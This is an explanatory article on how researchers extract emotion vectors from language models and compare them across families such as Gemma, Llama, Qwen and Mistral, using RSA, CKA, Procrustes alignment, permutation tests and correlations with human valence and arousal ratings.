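# How similar are the emotion representations of different language model families?

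## What is an emotion vector, and what is compared between models?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of these activations correspond to concepts, including emotions. For example, a model's activations on a story about a frightened character differ in a regular way from its activations on a story about a contented one. Researchers represent that difference as another list of numbers, called an emotion vector. Each model has its own emotion vectors. Developers release models in families, such as Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Models in a family share a name and a maker, and usually much of their design and training data. Researchers compare families by testing whether the emotion vectors are related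 to one another in the same way in each family, and whether a vector built in one model is useful in another.

"Emotion" here means a concept that a model represents, much as it represents colors or cities. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which later work uses as its reference point, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that such representations influence what Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. They add that this does not imply any subjective experience, and the comparison of families does not depend on whether models have any. The same "afraid" vector can become active for a character in a story, the user or the assistant, so the vectors are not specific to the model's own persona.

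### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at each layer as one line:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

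Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. $a_i^l$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and $f_i^l$ comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory for the whole network.

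The number of coordinates in each vector is the model's width. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists a width of 4,096 for both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B ("7B" means 7 billion parameters). Width can differ within a family. The three sizes of Gemma 2 have widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608, with 26, 42 and 46 layers respectively.

Many models come in two versions. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Further training to follow instructions turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. When a developer releases both, researchers can check whether an emotion representation was already there after pretraining.

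The standard way to compare two vectors within a model is their cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about .016 in size, so a value of .5 between two emotion vectors is far larger than expected by chance.

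### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself write twelve one-paragraph stories for each word on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The topics are mostly everyday situations, such as a neighbor wanting to install a fence or a student losing a scholarship. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one of the "nervous" stories, a player paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms. Without the ban, the vector for "nervous" might have represented little more than the word itself. The ban still allows other verbal clues, such as "sweaty palms".

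The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. For every story they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, on the reasoning that by then the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over the stories for one emotion $e$ gives a mean activation $\bar{x}_e$, and the emotion vector is that mean minus the mean over all 171 emotions:

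$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{x}_k$$

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as English narrative prose, paragraph length and the 100 topics, which appear equally often under every emotion. Without it, most emotions would look alike for reasons unrelated to emotion. Vectors inside language models already tend to share a common direction. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between pairs of token embeddings in the small model GPT-2, whereas random directions would average about 0. The subtraction also makes every emotion vector relative to the word list. The "calm" vector represents how calm differs from the list's average, so a different list would shift it.

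The last step is to clean the emotion vectors using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is called a principal component, and its share of the total spread is the variance it explains. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the method to activations on dialogues without emotional content (coding help, factual questions, office tasks) and took enough of the leading components to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those components. We can only guess what the removed directions encode, but word frequency, text length and formatting are likely candidates. The qualitative findings also held for the uncleaned vectors.

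This method yields a set of vectors for every layer, so a study has to choose which layer to use. The main results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, whose total number of layers Anthropic has not disclosed. That depth was chosen because early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the words themselves, while later ones combine that tone with context. One test changed a single digit in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active, chiefly in the later layers and most clearly just before the assistant's reply.

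Because the method is explicit, others can apply it to models whose weights are public. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied it to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors from one Gemma 4 model and from the open model Apertus-8B.

### Valence, arousal and the figures for Claude

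Psychologists have long described emotions by a few continuous qualities. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Terror is unpleasant and highly aroused, gloom is unpleasant and subdued, and serenity is pleasant and subdued. A map of emotions by these two qualities is called the affective circumplex. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a study of emotion in language models, explains that some accounts add dominance, the sense of being in control.

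Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these qualities by running a principal component analysis on the 171 emotion vectors. The first component explains about 27% of the variance and orders the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains about 14% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. (One figure caption gives 26% and 15%; Hollowell traced the mismatch and uses the values on the figures' axes.) To test whether these components correspond to valence and arousal, the researchers compared each emotion's position with human ratings, available for 45 of the 171 words. The first component correlates with rated valence at .81, and the second with rated arousal at .66.

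Later studies measure other models against these correlations. Squaring them shows that the valence ratings account for only about two thirds of the variation along the first component, and the arousal ratings for somewhat less than half of the variation along the second. Forty-five words is also a small sample. In Hollowell's replication, a valence correlation of .72 had a 95% interval from .54 to .85, which includes Claude's value. Even within Claude, the arousal axis is less settled than the valence axis, and lies along a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

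The two components together explain only about 41% of the variance, so two models could match on both axes and still differ in many other ways, such as how close guilt is to shame. The cosines between individual emotion vectors show the rest of the arrangement. In Claude, fear is close to anxiety and sadness is close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this especially surprising and regard it as a sanity check. They expect that a much simpler model of word meaning might show something similar.

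### Why the numbers of two models do not line up

A "joyful" vector from Llama and one from Gemma often can't be compared by cosine, because cosine requires both vectors to have the same number of coordinates. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) could not compute cosines even among the three sizes of Gemma 2, because one size's vectors have 2,304 coordinates and another's have 4,608.

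Emotion vectors from two models can't be compared directly, even when the models have the same width. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine can be computed, but there is no reason to expect coordinate 812 to represent the same thing in both models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every operation that takes input from the residual stream or adds to it does so through a matrix of learned weights. If the whole stream is rotated and the matching rotation is applied to all those matrices, the model computes the same function "with completely different coordinates". They tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after a small change to its normalization step, and its prediction error barely changed. *ARO* (2026) restates the result for current designs, where one rotation applied consistently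 from the embeddings to the output leaves the computation exactly unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows how rotation affects cosines. Suppose that in one model joy is (1, 0) and fear is (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is −0.8. A second model has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, which puts joy at (0, 1) and fear at (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine between joy and fear is still −0.8, but the cosine between the two models' joy vectors is 0, as is the cosine between their fear vectors. Someone who looked only at these cross-model cosines would conclude that the models had nothing in common, even though they differ only by a rotation.

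The coordinates of separately trained models differ because training starts from random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if their random starting weights differ, even if their training data were identical. *SharedSAE* (2026) checks how well coordinates correspond by matching each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another model's. The median correlation was only .14 in absolute value.

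Elhage and colleagues examine an exception to the theory: in real models, some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other, which they suspect the training algorithm causes. If anything, this makes naive comparison less reliable, because a few huge coordinates can dominate a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions in a base model with directions in a model derived from it, whose coordinates should correspond fairly well to the base model's. Raw cosines still ranged from .63 to .99 within a single model pair, depending on the data split, and the study does not interpret them.

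A rotation preserves which of a model's emotion vectors are close, opposite, or unrelated. These relations make up the model's emotion geometry. Comparisons between families either use the relations directly or first fit a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

Claude contains two sets of emotion vectors that point in different directions but have similar geometry. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted both sets from dialogues between two speakers, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and the other for the emotion of the other party. The two vectors for a given emotion are nearly perpendicular, but the 171-by-171 tables of cosines between the emotions in each set closely resemble each other.

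### Same arrangement, same information, same effect

So two models can represent emotions alike in one sense but not in another. In the weakest sense, they arrange emotions the same way, with fear near anxiety and far from contentment in both models, and likewise for the other emotions. This doesn't tell us which directions represent the emotions. Claude's two sets of speaker vectors have the same arrangement, yet a detector built from one set would pick up almost nothing of the other.

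To support a claim about readable information, researchers use a probe, which is a direction or simple classifier applied to a model's activations to tell whether a concept is present. Even if two models both contain enough information to tell anger from disgust, a probe made in one may not work in the other after a map connects their coordinates. A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker has, including emotions the speaker hides. It was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue they tested, compared with under 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

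A model may carry information that doesn't affect what it writes, so researchers test a vector's effect on behavior separately. In a method called steering, they add the vector to the model's activations while it runs and observe what changes. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is evidence that the vectors have a causal role in one model. Cosine similarities can't show whether Claude's "hostile" vector, or Llama's, would have the same effect in Gemma.

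Reichman and colleagues measured geometry, probe accuracy and steering separately, and their results show why this is useful. They compared emotion directions from artificial sentences with those from human-written text. On English text, the average cosine was .84 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and .93 in the instruction-tuned version, so tuning appeared to make the directions more consistent. Probe accuracy on the same English datasets fell from 47% to 40%. This drop is within the spread of their results and may not be real, but probe accuracy did not improve with the closer match in direction.

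## How can two emotion spaces be compared when their coordinates differ?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare the relations among emotion vectors in one model with those in the other. Procrustes alignment and regression instead fit a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

Three toy models show how these measures behave. Each has four emotions and two coordinates, the first for pleasantness and the second for arousal.

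| Emotion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| excited | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| calm | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| sad | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −0.5) |
| angry | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0.5) |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine between A's vector and B's vector is 0 for every emotion. Model C is model A with the second axis, arousal, halved. The same emotions remain distinct, but differences in arousal are half as large.

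### Comparing similarity tables

RSA comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or a computational model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. For emotion vectors, the first step is to compute the cosine between every pair of emotions within each model, which gives that model's similarity table. The second step is to correlate the two tables:

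$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(\cos(x_i,x_j),\ \cos(y_i,y_j)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for emotion $i$ in one model and $y_i$ is the vector for the same emotion in the other. The comparison counts each pair of emotions once and excludes the diagonal, which is always 1. With $n$ emotions that leaves $n(n-1)/2$ entries, or 15 for six emotions and 14,535 for 171. Many papers use distances (1 minus the cosine) instead, which gives the same correlation.

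In model A, the cosine is −1 for the two opposite pairs, excited–sad and calm–angry, and 0 for the other four pairs. Model B has the same table, so RSA is 1. In model C, the opposite pairs still have a cosine of −1, but excited–calm and sad–angry have a cosine of .6, and excited–angry and calm–sad have a cosine of −.6. The Pearson correlation between the tables of A and C is .69, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries, is .87.

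RSA is therefore a family of measures. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA lets the analyst choose both the distance and the final statistic, whereas CKA and Procrustes fix them by definition. Hollowell compares two tables using the cosine between their entries instead of a correlation, which would give .76 for A and C. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses Spearman correlation on "correlation distances", which subtract each vector's average coordinate before comparing directions. A rotation can change that average, so this version isn't strictly invariant to rotation, whereas RSA on cosines is.

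RSA on cosines also ignores vector length, but it depends on the origin, because adding the same vector to every emotion changes the angles between them. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues used RSA to compare word vectors inside eight instruction-tuned models with the word associations those models produce. They first subtracted the average word vector, much as the recipe for emotion vectors does.

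A single number for all pairs can also hide local differences. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits* notes that standard RSA doesn't separate local neighborhoods from the broad layout. If two models both keep pleasant emotions apart from unpleasant ones, thousands of entries will agree, even if only one of them places guilt next to shame.

CKA works with inner products, so longer vectors count for more. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per emotion and one column per coordinate, and $Y$ the matrix for the other model, with the mean subtracted from every column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give linear CKA as

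$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\ \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number results from writing out each model's table of inner products between emotions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and taking the cosine between the two tables, diagonals included. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation and overall scale, but not stretching along one direction.

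CKA is 1 for A and B. For A and C, the matrices $X^\top X$, $Y^\top Y$ and $Y^\top X$ are diagonal, with entries (4, 4), (4, 1) and (4, 2) respectively, so CKA is $(16+4)/(\sqrt{32}\cdot\sqrt{17})$, or about .86.

CKA and RSA are closely related. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) report in *Centered Kernel Distance* that the distance corresponding to CKA is proportional to the distance between two RSA tables if the tables hold squared Euclidean distances and the analyst removes their row and column averages. In everyday use, though, RSA on cosines discards vector lengths and the diagonal, which CKA keeps.

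### Fitting a map from one model to the other

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one set of vectors closest to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \|XR - Y\|_F$$

The solution comes from a standard decomposition, $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, and is $R = UV^\top$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how strongly the two sets agree along each matched direction. Their sum gives a normalized similarity:

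$$\text{Procrustes similarity} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\|X\|_F\ \|Y\|_F}$$

A rotation maps A exactly onto B, so this similarity is 1. No rotation brings A closer to C, because their axes already line up and only the lengths differ. The singular values are 4 and 2, so the similarity is $6/(\sqrt{8}\cdot\sqrt{5})$, or about .95.

The method extends to models of different widths. Hollowell compared the three sizes of Gemma 2 by fitting one rigid map and one overall scale factor for each pair of models. Such a map preserves every angle when the target space is wider than the source, but when the target is narrower, it projects the vectors into fewer dimensions and some distances shrink.

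Regression drops the requirement that the map be rigid. It looks for any matrix $B$ that predicts one model's vectors from the other's, and the usual score is the share of variance the prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|XB - Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

Such a linear map can turn A into C by halving the second axis, and C back into A by doubling it, so $R^2$ is 1 in both directions. But the two directions can give different scores. Suppose a fourth model did not represent arousal, and placed excited and calm at (1, 0) and sad and angry at (−1, 0). Regression from A would predict the fourth model's coordinates perfectly, but regression from the fourth model would explain only half of A's variance.

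| Measure | A and B | A and C | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, no alignment | 0 | .95 | length of each vector |
| RSA on cosines, Pearson | 1 | .69 | rotation, length of each vector |
| RSA on cosines, Spearman | 1 | .87 | rotation, length of each vector |
| Linear CKA | 1 | .86 | rotation, overall scale |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | .95 | rotation, overall scale |
| Regression $R^2$ | 1 | 1 | rotation, overall scale, stretching of the source |

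Models A and C score anywhere from .69 to 1, depending on the measure. Two models with an RSA of .7 in one study may be as similar as two with a CKA of .9 in another, so scores from different measures can't be compared.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is close to 1, the best rotation and scale leave little error, and regression also predicts well. But good regression predictions don't guarantee a CKA close to 1. For models A and C, regression predicts perfectly while CKA is only .86.

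One argument for ignoring stretching is that the next layer's weights can undo a stretch just as they can undo a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring it, because networks trained from different random starting weights tend to share the same high-variance directions. A measure that ignores stretching misses this, giving the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest. For emotions, regression is the better test of whether two models make the same distinctions, while CKA and Procrustes are better tests of whether those distinctions are equally prominent in both models.

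### Few emotions in many dimensions

All of these measures can go wrong when a study has few emotions and thousands of coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that doesn't change when a representation is stretched gives the same result for every representation with at least as many coordinates as examples. With 171 emotions and 4,096 coordinates, for example, linear regression can map each emotion vector exactly to its target, even if the labels have been scrambled. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, and test it on data they left out of the fit.

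Less obviously, CKA can be close to 1 even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. Six random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and after subtracting their mean, every pair has a cosine of about −0.2. A second, unrelated set of six has the same properties, so the two tables of inner products are almost identical and CKA is close to 1.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for this case. For $N$ random vectors in two spaces of equal width $P$, it reduces to

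$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

Six vectors in 4,096 dimensions give .998. Even 171 purely random vectors would give .96.

RSA behaves differently because a correlation removes the value that all entries share and compares only the deviations from it. For random vectors the deviations are noise, so RSA averages about 0, but with only 15 entries a single comparison can easily come out at .25 or −.25 by chance. Hollowell's score, the cosine between table entries, keeps the shared value, so it would be close to 1 for six random centered vectors. With 171 emotions the shared value is only about −.006, so this hardly matters for Hollowell's comparisons.

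Xiong and colleagues trace the inflation to the diagonal of the inner-product table, which holds each vector's product with itself. These entries are large whatever the vectors represent. A "debiased" version of CKA leaves them out, and its scores can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. They then compared image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who saw the same images. Standard CKA was equally high whether the images were in the right order or shuffled.

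Debiasing also has limits. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased in every case. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual correction can make similarity look far too low when researchers record only a small sample of neurons. This matters less for language models, because researchers can record every coordinate of a layer. The size of the error depends on the participation ratio, which measures how many directions effectively share the variance. Hollowell found values between about 7 and 8.4 for the emotion vectors of Gemma 2. At those values, with thousands of coordinates, the formula of Chun and colleagues gives a shortfall of less than 1%. A more serious problem is that the correction treats the stimuli as random draws from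 a larger population, whereas a list of six basic emotions is chosen by hand.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds that Procrustes alignment, like CKA, gives unrelated representations higher scores as the number of dimensions per example rises. This happens because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can turn a small set of vectors, such as those for six emotions, onto almost any other set of the same size, limited only by the angles between vectors in each set.

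### Testing the map on emotions it has not seen

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* observes that there is no outside standard for a good similarity score, so researchers can judge a score only against controls within the comparison. For a fitted map, the most useful control is a held-out test, in which researchers fit the map on some emotions and score it on the others.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models that take both images and text. They did this separately for seven sources of stories and images. They then fitted a rotation from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on all six emotions and scored it on the same six. The average cosine between matched vectors was at least .98 for every source, but it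 still reached .87 when they replaced one model's vectors with random ones.

They then fitted the rotation on five emotions and scored it on the sixth, leaving out each emotion in turn. Random vectors now scored between 0 and .02, and the real vectors between .13 and .45, depending on the source.

Those held-out cosines are low compared with .98, but they can't be read as percentages of agreement. Five vectors determine a rotation only along the directions they span. The sixth vector usually has a part outside those directions, and the fit doesn't determine where that part should go. Xing and colleagues choose, among the equally good rotations, the one that changes the coordinates least. So even if Qwen3-VL were an exact rotated copy of Ministral-3, the held-out cosine could be well below 1.

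Using more emotions eases the problem. Hollowell split the 171 emotions into five groups, fitted the map on four of them, and predicted the vectors in the fifth. Besides computing the cosine, Hollowell ranked all 171 target vectors by their closeness to each prediction. Rank 1 means that the nearest vector belongs to the right emotion, which would happen by chance about once in 171 tries. When vectors were mapped from the smallest base version of Gemma 2 to the largest, every held-out emotion ranked first, and the median cosine with the correct vector was .972. This test is harder to pass by matching only the broad layout, because the prediction for "afraid" must be closer to the vector for "afraid" than to the vector for any other kind of fear.

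The entries of a similarity table overlap because each emotion appears in many pairs. A study that held out random pairs for testing would still train on other pairs containing the same emotions. Schiekiera and colleagues avoid this in their regressions by holding out whole words. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses cross-validation over conditions to keep models from overfitting to the stimuli.

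### Shuffling the labels

The overlap between entries also rules out the standard significance test for a correlation, which assumes that the entries are independent. A table for 171 emotions has 14,535 entries, and if they were independent, a correlation of just .017 would count as significant. But they all derive from 171 vectors, and changing one vector changes 170 entries.

A permutation test avoids the problem. The researcher shuffles the emotion names in one model, so that its "joy" vector might now carry the label "disgust", and recomputes the score. Shuffling whole emotions moves rows and columns of the table together and leaves the overlap intact. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the real one. Gröger and colleagues write it as

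$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles scoring at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

A study that fits a map has to refit it after every shuffle. Hollowell did this 10,000 times for the Gemma 2 comparison, and no shuffle matched the real result ($p \approx .0001$).

A perfect score can be weak evidence when there are few emotions. Toy models A and B score 1 on every aligned measure. But four emotions have only 24 orderings, and because A is a square, eight of them leave all its distances unchanged. A third of the orderings therefore score 1, so $p$ is .33. Six emotions have 720 orderings, so the lowest possible p-value is about .0014.

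Shuffling the labels also shows each measure's chance level. Over the 24 labelings of A and B, the average RSA (Pearson) is 0 and the average CKA is .67. CKA's average over all shuffles equals the square root of the product of the two participation ratios, divided by $n-1$. Applied to the variance shares that Xing and colleagues report for Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, this formula gives between .7 and .9 for their three sets of stories. Their median CKA between different models on the same source is .99, which is above chance but much closer to chance than to 0. Their median RSA of .95 is easier to interpret because its chance level is 0. CKA's chance level would be only about .05 for 171 vectors with a participation ratio of 8.

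This differs from the figure of .96 for 171 random vectors because most of the variance in real emotion vectors lies in a few directions, rather than being spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. Shuffling the labels preserves this structure, while replacing the vectors with random ones destroys it.

The choice of control matters mainly because researchers subtract the average over all emotions from each vector. The vectors then sum to zero, or nearly so after further cleaning, so the last one is minus the sum of the others. A rotation that maps five of six emotions onto their counterparts therefore also maps the "held-out" sixth onto its counterpart. Two unrelated sets of six random vectors, each with its mean subtracted, would pass a naive held-out test with a cosine close to 1.

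A control that uses independently drawn random vectors may not account for this, because those vectors don't sum to zero. They score about 0 on held-out emotions, which makes the real result look better than it is. Shuffling the labels keeps the real vectors and their zero sum, so the control scores rise too. Xing and colleagues also center the five training vectors again within each fit, which removes much of the advantage, and rerun all six fits for each of 500 shuffles. For Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the real scores were between 2.6 and 3.7 standard deviations above the shuffled average. This is good evidence of a shared arrangement, but the number of standard deviations doesn't measure its strength. For example, one set of random vectors reached 1.9, just under their threshold of 2, with a held-out cosine of only .02. The zero sum matters much less in Hollowell's design because each fit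 leaves out 34 or 35 emotions and the constraint fixes only their total.

A permutation test shows whether two models agree more than they would by chance, but not whether they differ. To test for a difference, Hollowell resampled the stories behind each emotion vector and compared each Gemma 2 model with itself. In every model, 95% of these comparisons gave table agreement of .9976 or more. Agreement between different sizes, and between base and instruction-tuned versions, ranged from .9917 to .9964. So the models differ by more than the sampling of stories explains, even though every score is above .99. The resampling varied only the stories, and a different list of emotions could shift the scores further.

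Studies that search for the best-matching layers need one more correction. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating the search after every shuffle and comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

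## Do different families order emotions by valence and arousal?

Human ratings offer an indirect way to compare families. Researchers have asked people to rate thousands of words for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation), and these ratings don't depend on any model's coordinates. If the main axes of Gemma's and Llama's emotion vectors both follow the valence ratings, the two models have that in common, even if nobody has compared them directly.

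Most studies follow the procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude. They find the first two principal components of a model's emotion vectors, then correlate them with valence and arousal ratings. The ratings aren't used to find the components, so the method doesn't bias the first component toward valence. Other studies fit an axis to the ratings, which gives higher correlations for the same vectors.

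### Valence in Gemma, Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Mistral

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The researchers took the 171 emotion words from the Claude study and had each model write nine stories per emotion. Both models then read both sets of stories, which separates the effect of the reading model from that of the writing model. At the best layer, the first component of Gemma's vectors correlated with human valence ratings at .83 on Gemma's stories and .79 on Apertus's. For Apertus's vectors, the correlations were .76 and .72. Claude's was .81, but that comes from a single layer, whereas the Gemma and Apertus figures are the highest from 40 and 31 layers respectively.

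Hollowell chose layer 31 of 46 in advance and used stories that Claude wrote. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the first component correlated with valence at .72 and with arousal at only −.13. None of 5,000 label shuffles gave a valence correlation that high, so a valence axis can form without instruction tuning. Part of the difference between .72 and Claude's .81 may come from how the emotions are spaced rather than how they are ordered. In the published plot for Claude, the most pleasant emotions form a separate group at one end, which tends to raise a linear correlation. Gemma's most pleasant emotions are not separated from the rest in this way.

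For Llama and Qwen, the evidence comes from text written by people. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit comments that annotators had labeled with one of 27 emotions, and subtracted the average activation on neutral comments. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated with valence at .89. But the valence scores were Llama's own ratings of the 27 emotion words, so the correlation doesn't compare the component with an independent reference.

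They also fitted axes to human ratings by regression on several components, which gave a valence correlation of .97 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some of this correlation is automatic because the regression was fitted and scored on the same 27 emotions. An ordinary regression on ten components would reach about .62 even with random ratings. A more demanding test used 44,728 words from a lexicon of human ratings. An axis fitted only to Llama's own ratings of the 27 emotions predicted the human valence ratings of these words with a correlation of .71.

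In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked models to classify Reddit comments by emotion and kept the activations from correctly classified comments. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on these activations to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then placed the emotions on a two-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible, rotated and scaled the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal, and tested the fit by shuffling the labels. The fit was significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

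These counts don't show that Gemma matches human ratings better than Mistral does. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so results from 36 layers are not independent. When Choi and Weber used cosine distance instead of classifier accuracy, they found broadly significant fits across all layers. Their test also scores valence and arousal together, so a map that matched only valence could pass. They left out Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, which classified too few comments correctly, so the results describe only models that did reasonably well at the task.

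Xing and colleagues studied three models and seven sources, which give 21 sets of vectors. The correlation with valence exceeds .8 in 14 sets, and the correlation with arousal exceeds .8 in four. But each set has only six emotions, so a correlation must reach .81 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | .81 | .66 | first two components |
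| Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | .72 | .67 | first two components |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma's stories | 171 | .83 | .43 | first two components, best layer for each |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus's stories | 171 | .79 | .20 | first two components, best layer for each |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma's stories | 171 | .76 | .45 | first two components, best layer for each |
| Apertus-8B, Apertus's stories | 171 | .72 | .21 | first two components, best layer for each |
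| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | .89 | .54 | best single component, Llama's own ratings |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | .97 | .95 | fitted to human ratings |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | .97 | .83 | fitted to human ratings |
| Qwen3-14B | 27 | .97 | .87 | fitted to human ratings |

The fitted correlations can't be compared with the unfitted ones, which range from .72 to .89 for valence and from .20 to .67 for arousal.

### The depth at which valence appears

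The correlation between valence and the first component reaches similar peaks in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but at very different depths. In Apertus, it stays below .1 from layer 2 to layer 16, then climbs steeply, to .69 at layer 21 on Apertus's stories and .57 on Gemma's, and remains high to the end. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation is already strong in the first half of the network. On Gemma's stories, it falls from .83 at layer 16 to .14 at layer 17 and never rises above .21 again. The drop comes at the same layer on Apertus's stories.

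Comparing families at a fixed relative depth can mislead. Layer 28 of Gemma-4-E4B is two thirds of the way through the model, and the correlation there is .10 on one set of stories and .02 on the other. Someone who looked only at that layer would conclude that the model has no valence axis.

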